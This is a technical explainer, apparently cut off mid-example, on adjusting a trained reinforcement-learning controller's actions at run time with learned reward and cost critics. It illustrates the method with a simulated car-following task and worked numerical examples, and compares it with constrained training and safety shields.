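# Adjusting a fixed policy's actions at deployment with learned reward and cost critics, compared with constrained training and shielding

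## A fixed policy, two critics and a set of allowed actions

Action refinement is a way to make a trained controller safer without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The controller, called a policy, is a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action. Before the machine carries out the action, a short computation adjusts it slightly using two learned estimates, one of the action's long-run reward and one of its safety cost.

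In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) place a correction stage of this kind after a policy network and train the two together, correcting actions with only the cost estimate. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) correct a finished policy's actions only at deployment, using both the reward and cost estimates.

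### The task and its two scores

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here, the controller) learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can either sample an action from a probability distribution or always choose the same action in a given state.

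Han and Feng's driving task serves as a running example. Their simulated car travels third in a line of vehicles, behind a human-style driver who speeds up and slows down. The state is nine numbers: the car's own speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), the same three for the vehicle ahead, the gap to that vehicle, and the speed and gap of the vehicle behind. The action is a single number from -1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The reward rises with speed and falls with harsh acceleration, jerk, and closing in on the vehicle ahead when the gap is already short.

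A separate score, the cost, measures safety. In this task, the cost at each moment is the closing speed divided by the gap, using the larger of the values for the vehicles ahead and behind. A car going 5 metres per second faster than a vehicle 25 metres in front has a cost of 0.2, which means they will collide in five seconds if neither changes speed. At the same closing speed, a gap of 10 metres gives a cost of 0.5.

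One could subtract the cost from the reward and have a single score. The trouble, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is choosing the size of the penalty: a small one may leave the policy reckless, and a large one can make it too timid to learn the task. A limit on cost states the requirement directly. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a cost limit d. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

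maximise J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Here t is the step number, and E is the average over everything random in the task. The discount factor γ makes later rewards and costs count for less. With γ = 0.99 and twenty decisions a second, a cost five seconds away counts about 37% as much as the same cost now. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows several cost functions, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain the method.

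The limit applies to the average, so a single drive can far exceed it. With d = 20, a policy that makes 99 drives with zero cost and one with a cost of 2,000 satisfies the limit. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts this kind of constraint with the stricter requirement of safety at every time step. Zhang and colleagues consider a limit on total cost suitable for something like energy use, but not for avoiding accidents. They instead limit the predicted future cost in each state the agent visits.

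### What the critics estimate

A per-state limit needs a prediction of future cost, and this is what the cost critic supplies:

Q_c(s, a) = the expected discounted total of future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on

The reward critic Q_r(s, a) is defined the same way, with reward in place of cost. Neither quantity can be computed exactly for a car in traffic, so in practice each critic is a neural network fitted to data, and its estimates can be wrong.

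Two related functions leave the action out. V_r(s) and V_c(s) are the expected future reward and cost when the policy chooses the first action as well. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a beginner's tutorial, gives the link: V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. If the policy always gives the same action in a state, V_c(s) is simply Q_c at that action. The difference A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) - V_c(s) is the cost advantage, which measures how much more future cost an action brings than the policy's own behaviour. (For reward an advantage is good news. For cost a positive one is bad.)

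Suppose the policy proposes a throttle of 0.3, the nominal action a0. If the cost critic Q_c estimates the future cost of this action at 6 and that of a gentler throttle of 0.1 at 4.5, the cost advantage of 0.1 is -1.5. However, Q_c is defined for a car that departs from the policy for one step and then follows it unmodified. Refinement may intervene at every step, so the critic only approximates the refined car's future cost.

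### A slope in the action, not in the weights

Refinement uses a critic's action gradient, as well as its value at a0, to determine which way to change the action. The cost critic's action gradient, ∇_a Q_c(s, a), is the rate at which the predicted cost changes as the action changes, with the state held fixed. For the car this is one number, an ordinary slope. If the slope at 0.3 is 8, easing the throttle to 0.25 should lower the predicted cost by about 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. If the reward critic has a slope of 3 at the same point, the same change should lower the predicted reward by about 0.15. For a robot arm with seven motors, the gradient is a list of seven slopes, one for each motor. Refinement changes the action in small steps, using the reward critic's gradient to raise predicted reward and the cost critic's gradient to lower predicted cost.

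Training can use the same slope for a different purpose, and it is easy to confuse the two. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed how to improve a policy π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, with an update of the form

change in θ ∝ average over states of [ ∇_θ π_θ(s) × ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = π_θ(s) ]

The factor ∇_a Q gives the direction in which the action should move, and ∇_θ π_θ converts that direction into changes to the policy's weights. Refinement uses only ∇_a Q and changes the action directly.

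Han and Feng's driving policy has roughly 130,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes they report. Updating these weights can change the car's behaviour in any state, including states where it was fine before. A refinement changes only one number for one control step, which lasts a twentieth of a second in their setting. At the next step, the unchanged policy proposes a new action.

### Keeping the action in the box

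A gradient step does not account for hardware limits. For example, a step of 0.25 from a throttle of 0.9 gives 1.15, which is outside the allowed range. Projection replaces such a point with the nearest one in the action set.

For most machines the action set is a box, meaning that each control has its own lower and upper bound. The projection is then very simple, because the squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per control, and each term can be made as small as possible on its own. The optimisation tutorial *Box* gives the result for a control u with bounds l and h:

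projection of u = max(l, min(u, h))

This means clipping each coordinate to its allowed range, so the throttle of 1.15 becomes 1. With steering as a second control, the point (0.4, -1.3) becomes (0.4, -1). Clipping is no longer correct when a limit ties controls together, as a tyre's grip does with braking and steering, and finding the nearest point then requires another method.

Projection onto the action set guarantees that the car can perform the action, but not that the action is safe. If the predicted cost is above the limit even at full braking (-1), projection brings any further step, such as one to -1.2 or -1.5, back to -1, so refinement cannot lower the predicted cost any further. Somewhat confusingly, Zhang and colleagues and Han and Feng also use "projection" for the steps that lower predicted cost. Those are gradient steps, and they may stop before the predicted cost falls to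 the limit.

### Where the safety constraint sits

Constrained training applies the cost limit d while the policy is learning. At each update, constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, searches the nearby policies whose estimated cost stays under d and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Any caution the policy learns is stored in its weights, so nothing extra has to run on the machine.

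A shield, or safety filter, works between the policy and the motors at run time. It checks the proposed action against a model or a learned risk estimate, and blocks, replaces or minimally corrects it if it fails. In a recent variant, *Certify, Then Select* (2026), the fixed policy supplies several candidate action sequences, a certificate rules out the unsafe ones, and a critic picks from the rest.

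Action refinement also works at run time, but it changes the proposed action gradually and takes both reward and cost into account. Han and Feng leave a0 alone if its predicted cost is already within the limit. Otherwise, they adjust it until the predicted cost falls below the limit or a fixed number of steps runs out. The car then takes the resulting action, even if its predicted cost is still over the limit.

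### Why leave the weights alone

A policy that is not safe enough cannot always be retrained. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, describe a policy that has already been trained and approved when its objective changes. Its weights cannot be changed because the data are no longer accessible, retraining costs too much, or any change to the policy would require a new round of validation. Retraining can be burdensome even without a formal approval process. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a study of fixed robot policies, notes that fine-tuning requires data and a redeployment every time conditions shift.

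Sometimes only the limit d has changed. For example, an operator may want a wider safety margin at night than by day, although the policy learned under a single value of d. According to *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that learn safe policies from recorded data typically assume a fixed or barely varying constraint. In a refinement, d is easy to change because it is a number in the run-time code, but whether the car's actual cost follows the new limit depends on the critics.

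Han and Feng's main reason for refinement is the gap between simulator and reality. Developers train policies in simulators because trial and error on a real road is slow and dangerous, but the real car has different brakes and tyres. One of their comparison policies learned only under the simulator's default physics, where its cost was 19.3 against a limit of 20. They then simulated the "real world" by cutting the braking force to between 20% and 50% of its default and the tyre grip to between 30% and 80%, along with other changes, and the policy's cost rose to 31.0. Refinement lets the car act more cautiously from the start, before anyone has collected enough real driving data to retrain the policy. However, critics trained in the same simulator may also be wrong about the new brakes.

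Training the policy and critic separately is also convenient from an engineering standpoint. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy purely by imitation, trains the critic separately, and combines them only when the agent acts. This avoids training the policy to maximise a critic that is still changing, a common source of instability.

The old approval does not carry over to the refined system. Validation covered the policy together with the actions it produced, and refinement changes those actions. A safety case therefore cannot rest on the weights being the same, and the refined system needs its own testing.

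### What has to be in place

The critics must be differentiable in the action, or there is no gradient to follow. Neural networks normally are, but lookup tables and yes-or-no collision checkers are not. The actions must also be continuous so that they can be adjusted in small steps. A throttle can move from 0.30 to 0.29, but there is no action between "change lane" and "stay". *G2MAF* (2026), a refinement method for teams of agents, handles discrete actions by shifting the scores the policy uses to pick one.

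OpenAI's tutorial page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains that searching for the best continuous action from scratch at every decision would be far too slow, so one trains a policy to supply the action directly. Refinement brings back a small part of that search, which is feasible because it starts from a0. Zhang and colleagues stress that gradient corrections work well when the starting point is already close to the best action, and they do not expect the steps to make up for a bad policy.

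On a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, Han and Feng measured 3.5 milliseconds for five refinement steps and 9.2 for fifteen, with 50 milliseconds available between decisions. The policy alone took 0.03 milliseconds, so refinement multiplies the computing time per decision by more than a hundred but still finishes in time. A smaller on-board computer would leave less spare time. Methods that need more computation may not finish in time. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) refines actions by differentiating through predicted futures in a learned simulator, which does not run in real time.

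The hardest requirement to check is that the critics' slopes are right. *RetraQ* (2026), which also steers a fixed policy with a critic's action gradient, points out that ordinary recorded runs contain only one action per state, so they reveal little about how a slightly different action would have turned out. A critic can therefore predict cost quite well along the policy's usual path and still have a slope there that points the wrong way. Hossain and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea on simulated walking and running robots, taking a single step from a fixed policy's action along a reward critic's gradient. This made performance worse more often than better.

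## The refinement loop, step by step

Han and Feng build their refinement around an optimisation problem that the car would ideally solve at every control step:

maximise Q_r(s, a) - β ‖a - a0‖² over the action set, subject to Q_c^η(s, a) ≤ d

The term ‖a - a0‖² is the squared distance from the nominal action a0, or (a - a0)² for a single control. The weight β sets how much this distance counts against an action. The penalty is there because critics tend to be less reliable for actions unlike the ones they learned from, and staying close to a0 limits the effect of their errors.

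Q_c^η, the upper-tail cost, is the average over only the worst outcomes in the cost critic's predicted distribution, whereas the ordinary Q_c averages over all outcomes that might follow an action. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets where the tail begins. At η = 0.9 the average covers the worst tenth of outcomes, and at η = 0.25 it covers the worst three quarters. Raising η can never lower the predicted cost, so it makes the limit harder to meet. Han and Feng start with a high η, when the car has little experience of its new surroundings, and lower it as data come in.

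### The algorithm, line by line

With neural networks as critics, this problem has no ready-made solution formula. The loop approximates the answer with a few gradient steps that start from a0:

```
a ← a0
repeat at most K times:
    if Q_c^η(s, a) ≤ d, leave the loop
    ã ← clip( a + α_r [ ∇_a Q_r(s, a) − 2β (a − a0) ] )
    a ← clip( ã − α_c ∇_a Q_c^η(s, ã) )
execute a0 + w(η) (a − a0)
```

Each pass begins with the safety test. If a0 already passes, the last line returns it unchanged.

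If a0 fails the test, the next line takes a step towards higher reward. It multiplies the step size α_r by the slope of the objective, which is the predicted reward minus the distance penalty. The penalty contributes nothing on the first pass, because a equals a0, but on later passes it pulls the action back towards a0. After each step, clipping returns each control to its allowed range.

The cost step comes next. It computes the gradient of the upper-tail cost at ã, where the reward step ended, and moves the action against that gradient with its own step size α_c. The loop then clips the action again and returns to the test.

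The last line blends the refined action with the nominal action a0. The weight w(η) is η clipped to [0, 1], so with η = 0.5 the car executes the point halfway between the two. This means η controls how much of the correction the car carries out, in addition to how pessimistic the cost estimate is.

The reward critic affects the action only when the nominal action breaks the limit, so the loop cannot speed up a policy that is safe but slow, even though doing so would better solve the optimisation problem above. This is arguably an advantage, since the loop leaves the policy's action unchanged when the predicted cost is within the limit. Once the limit is broken, however, the reward step acts on every control. If the car also had steering, and the predicted cost depended only on the throttle, the loop would still shift the steering towards higher predicted reward.

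The length of the cost step (a gradient step, despite the name "projection") depends only on α_c and the slope, not on how far the cost is above the limit, so the step may fall short of the safe set or go well past it.

Finally, the loop tests the action only at the start of a pass, so after K passes it hands over the last action unchecked.

### A worked example

A one-dimensional case shows all of this in numbers. Suppose the policy proposes a throttle of a0 = 0.8, and near this state the critics have the simple forms

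Q_r = 10 - 2(a - 1)²  and  Q_c = 2 + 10a

where Q_c stands for the upper-tail cost at whatever η is in use. The limit is d = 6, so only throttles up to 0.4 are acceptable, while the nominal action has a predicted cost of 10. Take β = 1 and a reward step of α_r = 0.1. The reward slope is 4(1 - a), the penalty adds -2(a - 0.8), and the cost slope is 10 everywhere.

With a cost step of α_c = 0.03, every cost step lowers the throttle by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. On the first pass the reward slope is 0.8, so the reward step raises the throttle to 0.88, and the cost step brings it down to 0.58. The first five passes go as follows:

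| Pass | Throttle at the start | Predicted cost | After the reward step | After the cost step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 10.00 | 0.880 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 7.80 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 6.92 | 0.757 | 0.457 |
| 4 | 0.457 | 6.57 | 0.743 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 0.443 | 6.43 | 0.737 | 0.437 |

More passes hardly help. The throttle settles at 0.433, where the reward step exactly cancels the cost step. The predicted cost there is 6.33, still above the limit.

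The reason is that the loop has a fixed exchange rate between reward and cost. At the resting point, α_r times the slope of the objective equals α_c times the slope of the cost. That is also the condition for maximising

Q_r(s, a) - β (a - a0)² - λ Q_c(s, a)  with  λ = α_c / α_r

In the example, λ is 0.3. To hold the throttle at 0.4, the penalty on cost has to balance a reward slope of 2.4 and a pull of 0.8 from the distance penalty, which takes a weight of 3.2 / 10 = 0.32. The loop therefore still depends on a fixed penalty, which a cost limit was supposed to replace, and uses the limit d only to determine when to stop.

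Setting the ratio to exactly 0.32 would not quite fix this either, because the throttle then approaches 0.4 from above without reaching it. After five passes, the predicted cost is still 6.04. The right ratio also depends on the slopes, which differ from state to state. Han and Feng timed the loop with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1 for reward and 0.05 and 0.3 for cost, which correspond to values of λ from 0.5 to 30.

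The distance penalty makes matters worse here because it pulls towards an action known to break the limit. With β = 0 and everything else unchanged, the throttle goes to 0.58, 0.448 and then 0.369, which is safe. Staying where the critics are trustworthy conflicts with getting away from a bad action, and the choice of β fixes the trade-off in advance for every state.

With the cost step raised to 0.05, the first pass moves the action from 0.8 to 0.88 and then down by 0.5 to 0.38. The predicted cost is now 5.8, so the second pass stops at the test. The action 0.38 is safe and only slightly more cautious than necessary. But after blending with η = 0.5, the car instead executes 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.38 - 0.8) = 0.59, which has a predicted cost of 7.9.

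The larger step can also turn almost identical proposals into very different actions. A nominal throttle of 0.40 just meets the limit, so the car executes it unchanged. If the nominal throttle is 0.41, the reward step raises it to 0.646 and the cost step lowers it to 0.146. A car hovering around the limit could switch between 0.40 and 0.146 twenty times a second. Passengers would notice the harsh acceleration and jerk, which the reward in this task penalises.

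### Choosing the steps

Most of the trouble in the example comes from step sizes. The length of a raw gradient step depends on how steep the critic is, which varies between states and between critics. A cost step size of 0.3, the larger of the two that Han and Feng timed, would take the example's throttle from 0.88 to -2.12, which clipping turns into full braking.

The usual remedy is to normalise the gradient, so that it sets only the direction and the step size sets the distance. Zhang and colleagues divide the gradient by its largest entry, so the control with the steepest slope moves by exactly the step size and the others by less. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, refine actions for reward alone and divide the gradient by its length plus a tiny constant, which avoids division by zero where the critic is flat. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable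 World Model* divides by the root mean square of the entries, so a typical control moves by about the step size however many controls there are.

With normalised steps, the furthest the loop can move an action is the step size times the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues use a step of 0.05 and at most 20 steps, enough to bring a control from 1 down to 0. Going from full throttle to full braking would take 40 steps. Tarasov and Katzschmann use two steps of 0.01, which can move an action by no more than 0.02. That may be enough to refine an action that is already good, but in the throttle example it would leave the predicted cost at 9.8 or higher. A loop meant for safety must be able to move the worst plausible nominal action to an acceptable one within the available computing time.

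Normalising does not help if the direction is wrong. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) used the slope of a learned cost model to correct a fixed policy's actions in a simulated chemical reactor. They compared an ordinary network with one built to be convex in the action, meaning that its cost surface is a single bowl. The ordinary network's slopes were mostly smaller, which normalising could fix. But the two networks' slopes often pointed in opposite directions, one towards raising the coolant temperature and the other towards lowering it, and normalising would only have made the wrong correction larger.

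Durkin and colleagues also had to tune the step size, because steps that were too large caused overshoot and instability. They offer a Newton step as an alternative, which divides the slope by the curvature and so chooses its own length. It heads for the bottom of the bowl, though, and not for the nearest point that meets a limit. That suits their reactor, where the cost is the deviation from target temperature and concentration and less is always better. For the car, the lowest predicted cost could mean needless braking. (In the throttle example the cost is a straight line with no curvature, so a Newton step does not exist at all.)

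The reward step size α_r also has an upper limit. In the example, the objective has a curvature of 4 + 2β, so the iteration converges only if α_r is below 2 / (4 + 2β). With β = 1 the limit is 0.33, well above the chosen 0.1. With β = 10 it drops to 0.083, and a step size of 0.1 makes the throttle oscillate in growing swings until clipping limits them. Anyone who raises β to keep the action close to a0 should therefore lower α_r as well.

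### Replacing the fixed exchange rate

The simplest way to keep the reward step from undoing the cost step is to omit the reward step. Zhang and colleagues' correction follows the gradient of [Q_c(s, a) - d]⁺, the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. Once the action meets the limit, the gradient vanishes and the action stops moving. In the example, eight steps of 0.05 lower the throttle from 0.8 to 0.4, where it stays. The action can overshoot the limit by at most one step, no ratio needs tuning, and each step needs one critic instead of two.

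The drawback is that the direction does not depend on reward. This hardly matters with one control, because there is only one way to reduce the cost, but with seven motors there may be many, and the steepest descent in cost can lose far more reward than necessary. Cost-only correction comes from *DC3* (2021), a method for general constrained optimisation. *DC3* trains the network that supplies the starting point with a penalty on constraint violations, so the correction starts close to the allowed region. A fixed policy trained under a looser limit, or none, may start much further away.

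An adaptive multiplier keeps the reward step but lets λ change inside the loop. After each pass,

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ (Q_c(s, a) - d))

where ρ is a small rate. While the predicted cost is above the limit the weight on cost keeps growing, so the action cannot come to rest on the wrong side. In the example, with λ starting at 0.3 and ρ = 0.01, the throttle reaches 0.393 on the fifth pass, with a predicted cost of 5.93. This is the same device that Lagrangian training applies to a policy's weights over many thousands of updates.

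The loop makes only five or fifteen passes at run time. If λ starts at zero in the example, the throttle after five passes is still 0.69 and the predicted cost is 8.9. A larger ρ makes λ adjust faster but increases the risk of oscillation. Zhang and colleagues found the training version very sensitive to this rate and advise changing the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. Carrying λ over from one control step to the next might help, since the traffic changes little in a twentieth of a second, but λ would be out of date after an abrupt change in traffic.

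One can also replace both critics by straight-line approximations at a0 and solve the resulting problem exactly. Write g_r and g_c for the two action gradients at a0. For a nominal action over the limit, and β above zero, the solution is

λ = max(0, [ 2β (Q_c(s, a0) - d) + g_r · g_c ] / ‖g_c‖²)
a = a0 + (g_r - λ g_c) / (2β)

where g_r · g_c is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the example g_r = 0.8 and g_c = 10, so λ = (8 + 8) / 100 = 0.16 and a = 0.8 + (0.8 - 1.6) / 2 = 0.4. One calculation lands exactly on the limit, with no step sizes at all. As β grows the reward drops out, and the formula approaches the closest-point correction common in safety filters.

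The formula worked perfectly because the example's cost is a straight line. Suppose instead that Q_c = 3.6 + 10a², which is also 10 at a0 but curves upwards. The true boundary is now at a throttle of 0.49, but the formula stops at 0.55, where the cost is 6.6, because it uses the steep slope at 0.8 for the whole step. Repeating the calculation from 0.55, while still measuring the distance penalty from 0.8, would bring the action much closer to the boundary, and aiming for a slightly lower limit would cover the remaining gap.

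The other difficulty is that closest-point corrections of this type have a closed-form solution only when there is a single constraint, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe learning methods. The edges of the action box are constraints too. If clipping shortens the correction in one control, the others would have to make up for it, and calculating how much requires a small numerical solver.

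A solver can be fast enough to run at every control step. *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (2026) uses a learned model of the robot's surroundings to turn refinement into a problem that a standard solver can finish without calling the network again. Refinement takes about 4 milliseconds per control step, roughly a hundredth of the time that a comparison method needs for 24 gradient updates. Most of that gap exists because each update has to predict eight steps ahead and work backwards through the prediction. A solver would speed up Han and Feng's loop much less, because a critic gives its long-run estimate in one evaluation.

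In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a closed-form correction for a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic predicts whether the robot will stay up over the next several steps. The correction solves an approximate problem exactly, so it is only as good as the critic's slope at a0, and none of the formulas above can detect an error in that slope. To address this, they train several copies of the critic and use the disagreement between them to set how much slack the constraint has.

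### Searching instead of stepping

Checking an action takes less compute than calculating a gradient because it needs only a forward pass through the critic. In Tarasov and Katzschmann's timings, drawing a single action from their policy took 1.11 milliseconds on a graphics card, drawing 32 and picking the one with the best critic score took 1.21, and adding two gradient steps for each brought the total to 1.59.

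A line search uses this by trying several distances along a fixed direction. In the example, once the loop has found that 0.38 is safe, it can search between 0.38 and the nominal 0.8 for a smaller correction by repeatedly testing the midpoint. The throttles 0.59, 0.485, 0.433 and 0.406 all fail, and 0.393 passes. These five checks find an action close to the true boundary, assuming only that the cost crosses the limit once between the two starting throttles. If it crosses more than once, the search still ends on an action that passes the test, but that action may not be the one nearest to a0.

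*SGPC* (2026) constructs safer reference actions during training without using a direction. It replaces the projection onto the predicted safe set with a search over a limited number of sampled actions around the policy's own. The same idea would work at run time when there are few controls. Han and Feng's car has only one, so the critics could score a grid of 201 throttle values, from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, in one batch. A grid search cannot get stuck on a slope or stop above the limit when a safe grid point exists. With seven motors, however, the same grid would have about 10¹⁶ points, too many to score. A grid search can also pick actions far from anything in the critics' training data, so the distance penalty still matters.

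Searching removes the dependence on the critic's slopes, but any stopping rule based on the critic still depends on the overall level of its estimates. *SGPC* points out that a general offset in the cost estimates shifts the effective threshold. If the example's critic underestimates the cost by 1 everywhere, its slope is still correct, but the test passes at a throttle of 0.5, where the true cost is 7.

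### Checking the action that the car will execute

Two of the faults in the example are that the loop never tests its final iterate and that nothing tests the blend. These faults are unrelated to how the loop finds its action, and each takes one extra evaluation of the cost critic to fix.

If the predicted cost changes linearly between a0 and the refined action, the blend's cost is the weighted average of their costs. In the example, an equal blend costs 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.8 = 7.9, which exceeds the limit of 6. To meet the limit, either the refined action in an equal blend would need a predicted cost of 2, which means a throttle of 0, or the current refined action would need a weight of at least about 0.95. Han and Feng keep this weight, η, strictly below 1, so their car never carries out the full correction. In their navigation task, η levels off at around 0.25 as data accumulate, after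 which the agent carries out only a quarter of each correction.

Blending returns control to the policy gradually as the car learns about its surroundings, softens sudden jumps, and halves the harm when the critics are wrong and the correction is a mistake. Han and Feng choose η by simulating the complete refined policy, including the blend, so the average cost of a drive can still stay within its limit even if the blended action falls short in individual states. But making the limit hold in each state, even just according to the critic, requires testing the blended action.

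A more careful version of the procedure could look like this:

```
if Q_c^η(s, a0) ≤ d, execute a0 and stop
run the loop, storing every action it visits and both critics' values for it
if no stored action meets the limit, execute the fallback and stop
a ← the stored action within the limit with the highest Q_r(s, a) − β ‖a − a0‖²
b ← a0 + w(η) (a − a0)
if Q_c^η(s, b) ≤ d, execute b; otherwise execute a
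```

Storing the visited actions follows *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model*, where the simulated body executes the best action found during refinement, which may be the policy's own, rather than the last one. The final line uses the equal blend of the nominal and refined actions only where it is harmless. For a nominal throttle of 0.8, the blend fails, so the car executes the refined value of 0.38. For a nominal throttle of 0.41, which the loop had lowered to 0.146, the blend is 0.278 with a predicted cost of 4.8, so the car executes the blend and avoids part of the jump.

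### When no safe action turns up

The loop may fail because it ran out of steps or because no action in the box meets the limit, and nothing in the loop distinguishes the two cases. The second can easily happen in traffic, because Han and Feng's cost counts the vehicle behind as well as the one ahead, so hard braking reduces one risk and increases the other. With short gaps on both sides, the predicted cost may be lowest somewhere in the middle of the throttle range and still be above 6 there.

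Han and Feng's algorithm has no separate branch for states in which no action looks safe. An easy improvement is to execute the stored action with the lowest predicted cost. This needs no new components and also gives the controller a sensible action if the computation overruns its 50 milliseconds. However, it still relies on the cost critic, which may rank actions poorly in these states because they are likely to be rare in the training data.

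Another option is to add a separate recovery policy. Zhang and colleagues describe Recovery RL, in which a second policy, trained only to reduce risk, takes over whenever the main policy's action looks too dangerous. Combined with refinement, the recovery policy would take over only after the loop had failed, and the main policy's weights could stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues warn that recovery policies tend to be overly cautious, and that the two policies can work against each other and leave the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region. A recovery policy also needs training data from dangerous situations.

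The fallback can also be a fixed rule with no learned component, such as moderate braking with the hazard lights on. Engineers can analyse such a rule in advance, and errors in the critics can affect when it starts but not what it does. But the rule has to suit the situation. Full braking is a poor default for a car with a lorry close behind, and a drone or a walking robot may have no action equivalent to stopping.

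## Preparing the critics

The refinement loop uses the critics to decide when to stop and to compute both directions for adjusting the action, so errors in the critics can cause errors in the car's actions. The critics' training therefore matters at least as much as the loop's step sizes.

### Learning from the next step

One way to train a cost critic is to run the car, add up the discounted costs that follow each action, and fit the network to these totals. But the totals arrive late and vary a lot from drive to drive. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, needs only one recorded step at a time. Suppose the car was in state s, took action a, incurred cost c and reached state s'. Training then moves the estimate Q_c(s, a) towards the target

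c + γ Q_c(s', π(s'))

The target is the observed cost plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state, where π(s') is the action the policy would choose there. With c = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and an estimate of 5 for the next state, the target is 5.15. If the current estimate is 6, training lowers it toward 5.15. The reward critic learns the same way, with r in place of c.

Because each target contains another estimate, errors spread from state to state. Han and Feng prove that if every update is exact, each round reduces the largest error to γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 rounds to reduce an error to 1% of its original size. The proof does not cover a neural network's approximation errors.

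To help with unfamiliar brakes and tyres, Han and Feng also give their critics five numbers that should reflect how the car currently responds. A separate network, the encoder, computes these numbers from 128 recorded steps. The encoder and critics learn together in simulated environments with varied physics. The cost critic can then predict a higher cost for the same throttle in a car with weak brakes. Before the first real drive there are no recorded steps, so Han and Feng draw the five numbers at random.

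### Which policy's future

Each critic estimates future reward or cost under the policy that chooses the action π(s') in the target. Han and Feng use the unrefined policy's action there, so their critics don't account for any later refinements.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the unrefined policy incurs a cost of 0.2 at every step, a gentler action incurs 0.1, and no action has any later effect. With γ = 0.99, the unrefined policy's total cost is 0.2 / (1 - 0.99) = 20, and the total for driving gently throughout is 10. But the critic's estimate for the gentle action is 0.1 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.9. With a limit of d = 15, even an action with no cost would have an estimate of 19.8 and fail the test. The loop therefore makes the vehicle brake as hard as its steps allow, although driving gently throughout would meet the limit.

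Here the mismatch makes the car too cautious, because the cost critic's estimate includes future risk that later refinements would remove. The reward critic is more likely to overestimate future reward, since later refinements will also slow the car somewhat.

The example also shows how little a single action matters at twenty decisions a second. The estimates are 20 for the policy's own action and 19.9 for the gentle one. They differ by half a per cent, so a one per cent error in either could reverse their order.

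Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, refine the actions of an imitation-trained policy with a reward critic, but they train that critic on recorded actions alone. They keep refined actions out of the critic's target because a refined action depends on the critic's errors. The target would pass those errors back to the previous state, and repeated updates would build them up into a serious overestimate.

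### Predicting a distribution of costs

An ordinary critic predicts only an average, so it can't be used to calculate an upper-tail cost. Han and Feng use implicit quantile networks, which take an extra input τ between 0 and 1 and return the matching quantile Z_τ(s, a). For τ = 0.9, this is the total cost that nine out of ten drives stay below.

The network learns quantiles through an uneven penalty. If δ is the target minus the prediction, the quantile loss is

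|τ - 1[δ < 0]| × |δ|

where 1[δ < 0] equals 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is one unit too low costs 0.9, and one that is one unit too high costs 0.1. The loss is smallest when nine tenths of the targets lie below the prediction. Han and Feng replace |δ| with a Huber function, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, to make training more stable.

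The targets are again temporal differences. Training draws several levels τ_i for the current step and τ_j for the next, and averages the loss over all pairs of

δ_ij = c + γ Z_τj(s', π(s')) - Z_τi(s, a)

The upper-tail cost Q_c^η is then the average of the quantiles from η to 1. Suppose an action has five predicted quantiles, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 16, each standing for a fifth of the possible outcomes:

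| η | Quantiles in the average | Upper-tail cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 16 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2, 4, 7, 16 | 7.25 |
| 0.4 | 4, 7, 16 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 7, 16 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 |

With a limit of 8, the action passes at η = 0.2 and fails at η = 0.4. At η = 0.8, the decision depends on a single quantile, which is also the hardest to learn because few drives turn out that badly. Han and Feng warn that tail estimates can be inaccurate if the training data lack edge cases.

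The upper-tail cost is sure to rise with η only if the quantiles are in order, and the loss does not force a network to output a higher value at τ = 0.9 than at τ = 0.8. A simple safeguard is to evaluate the network at a fixed set of levels between 0 and 1, sort the outputs and average the top share. Fixed levels also prevent the test from giving different results in identical states, as it can with random levels.

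The spread of the quantiles reflects how much outcomes vary in the training data, not how little the critic has learned about an action. The critic can therefore predict a narrow but completely wrong distribution for an unfamiliar action, and raising η gives little protection against this error.

### Accurate values, wrong slopes

In the earlier throttle example, the true cost was 2 + 10a. Suppose the critic has instead learned

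2 + 10a + 0.1 sin(200a)

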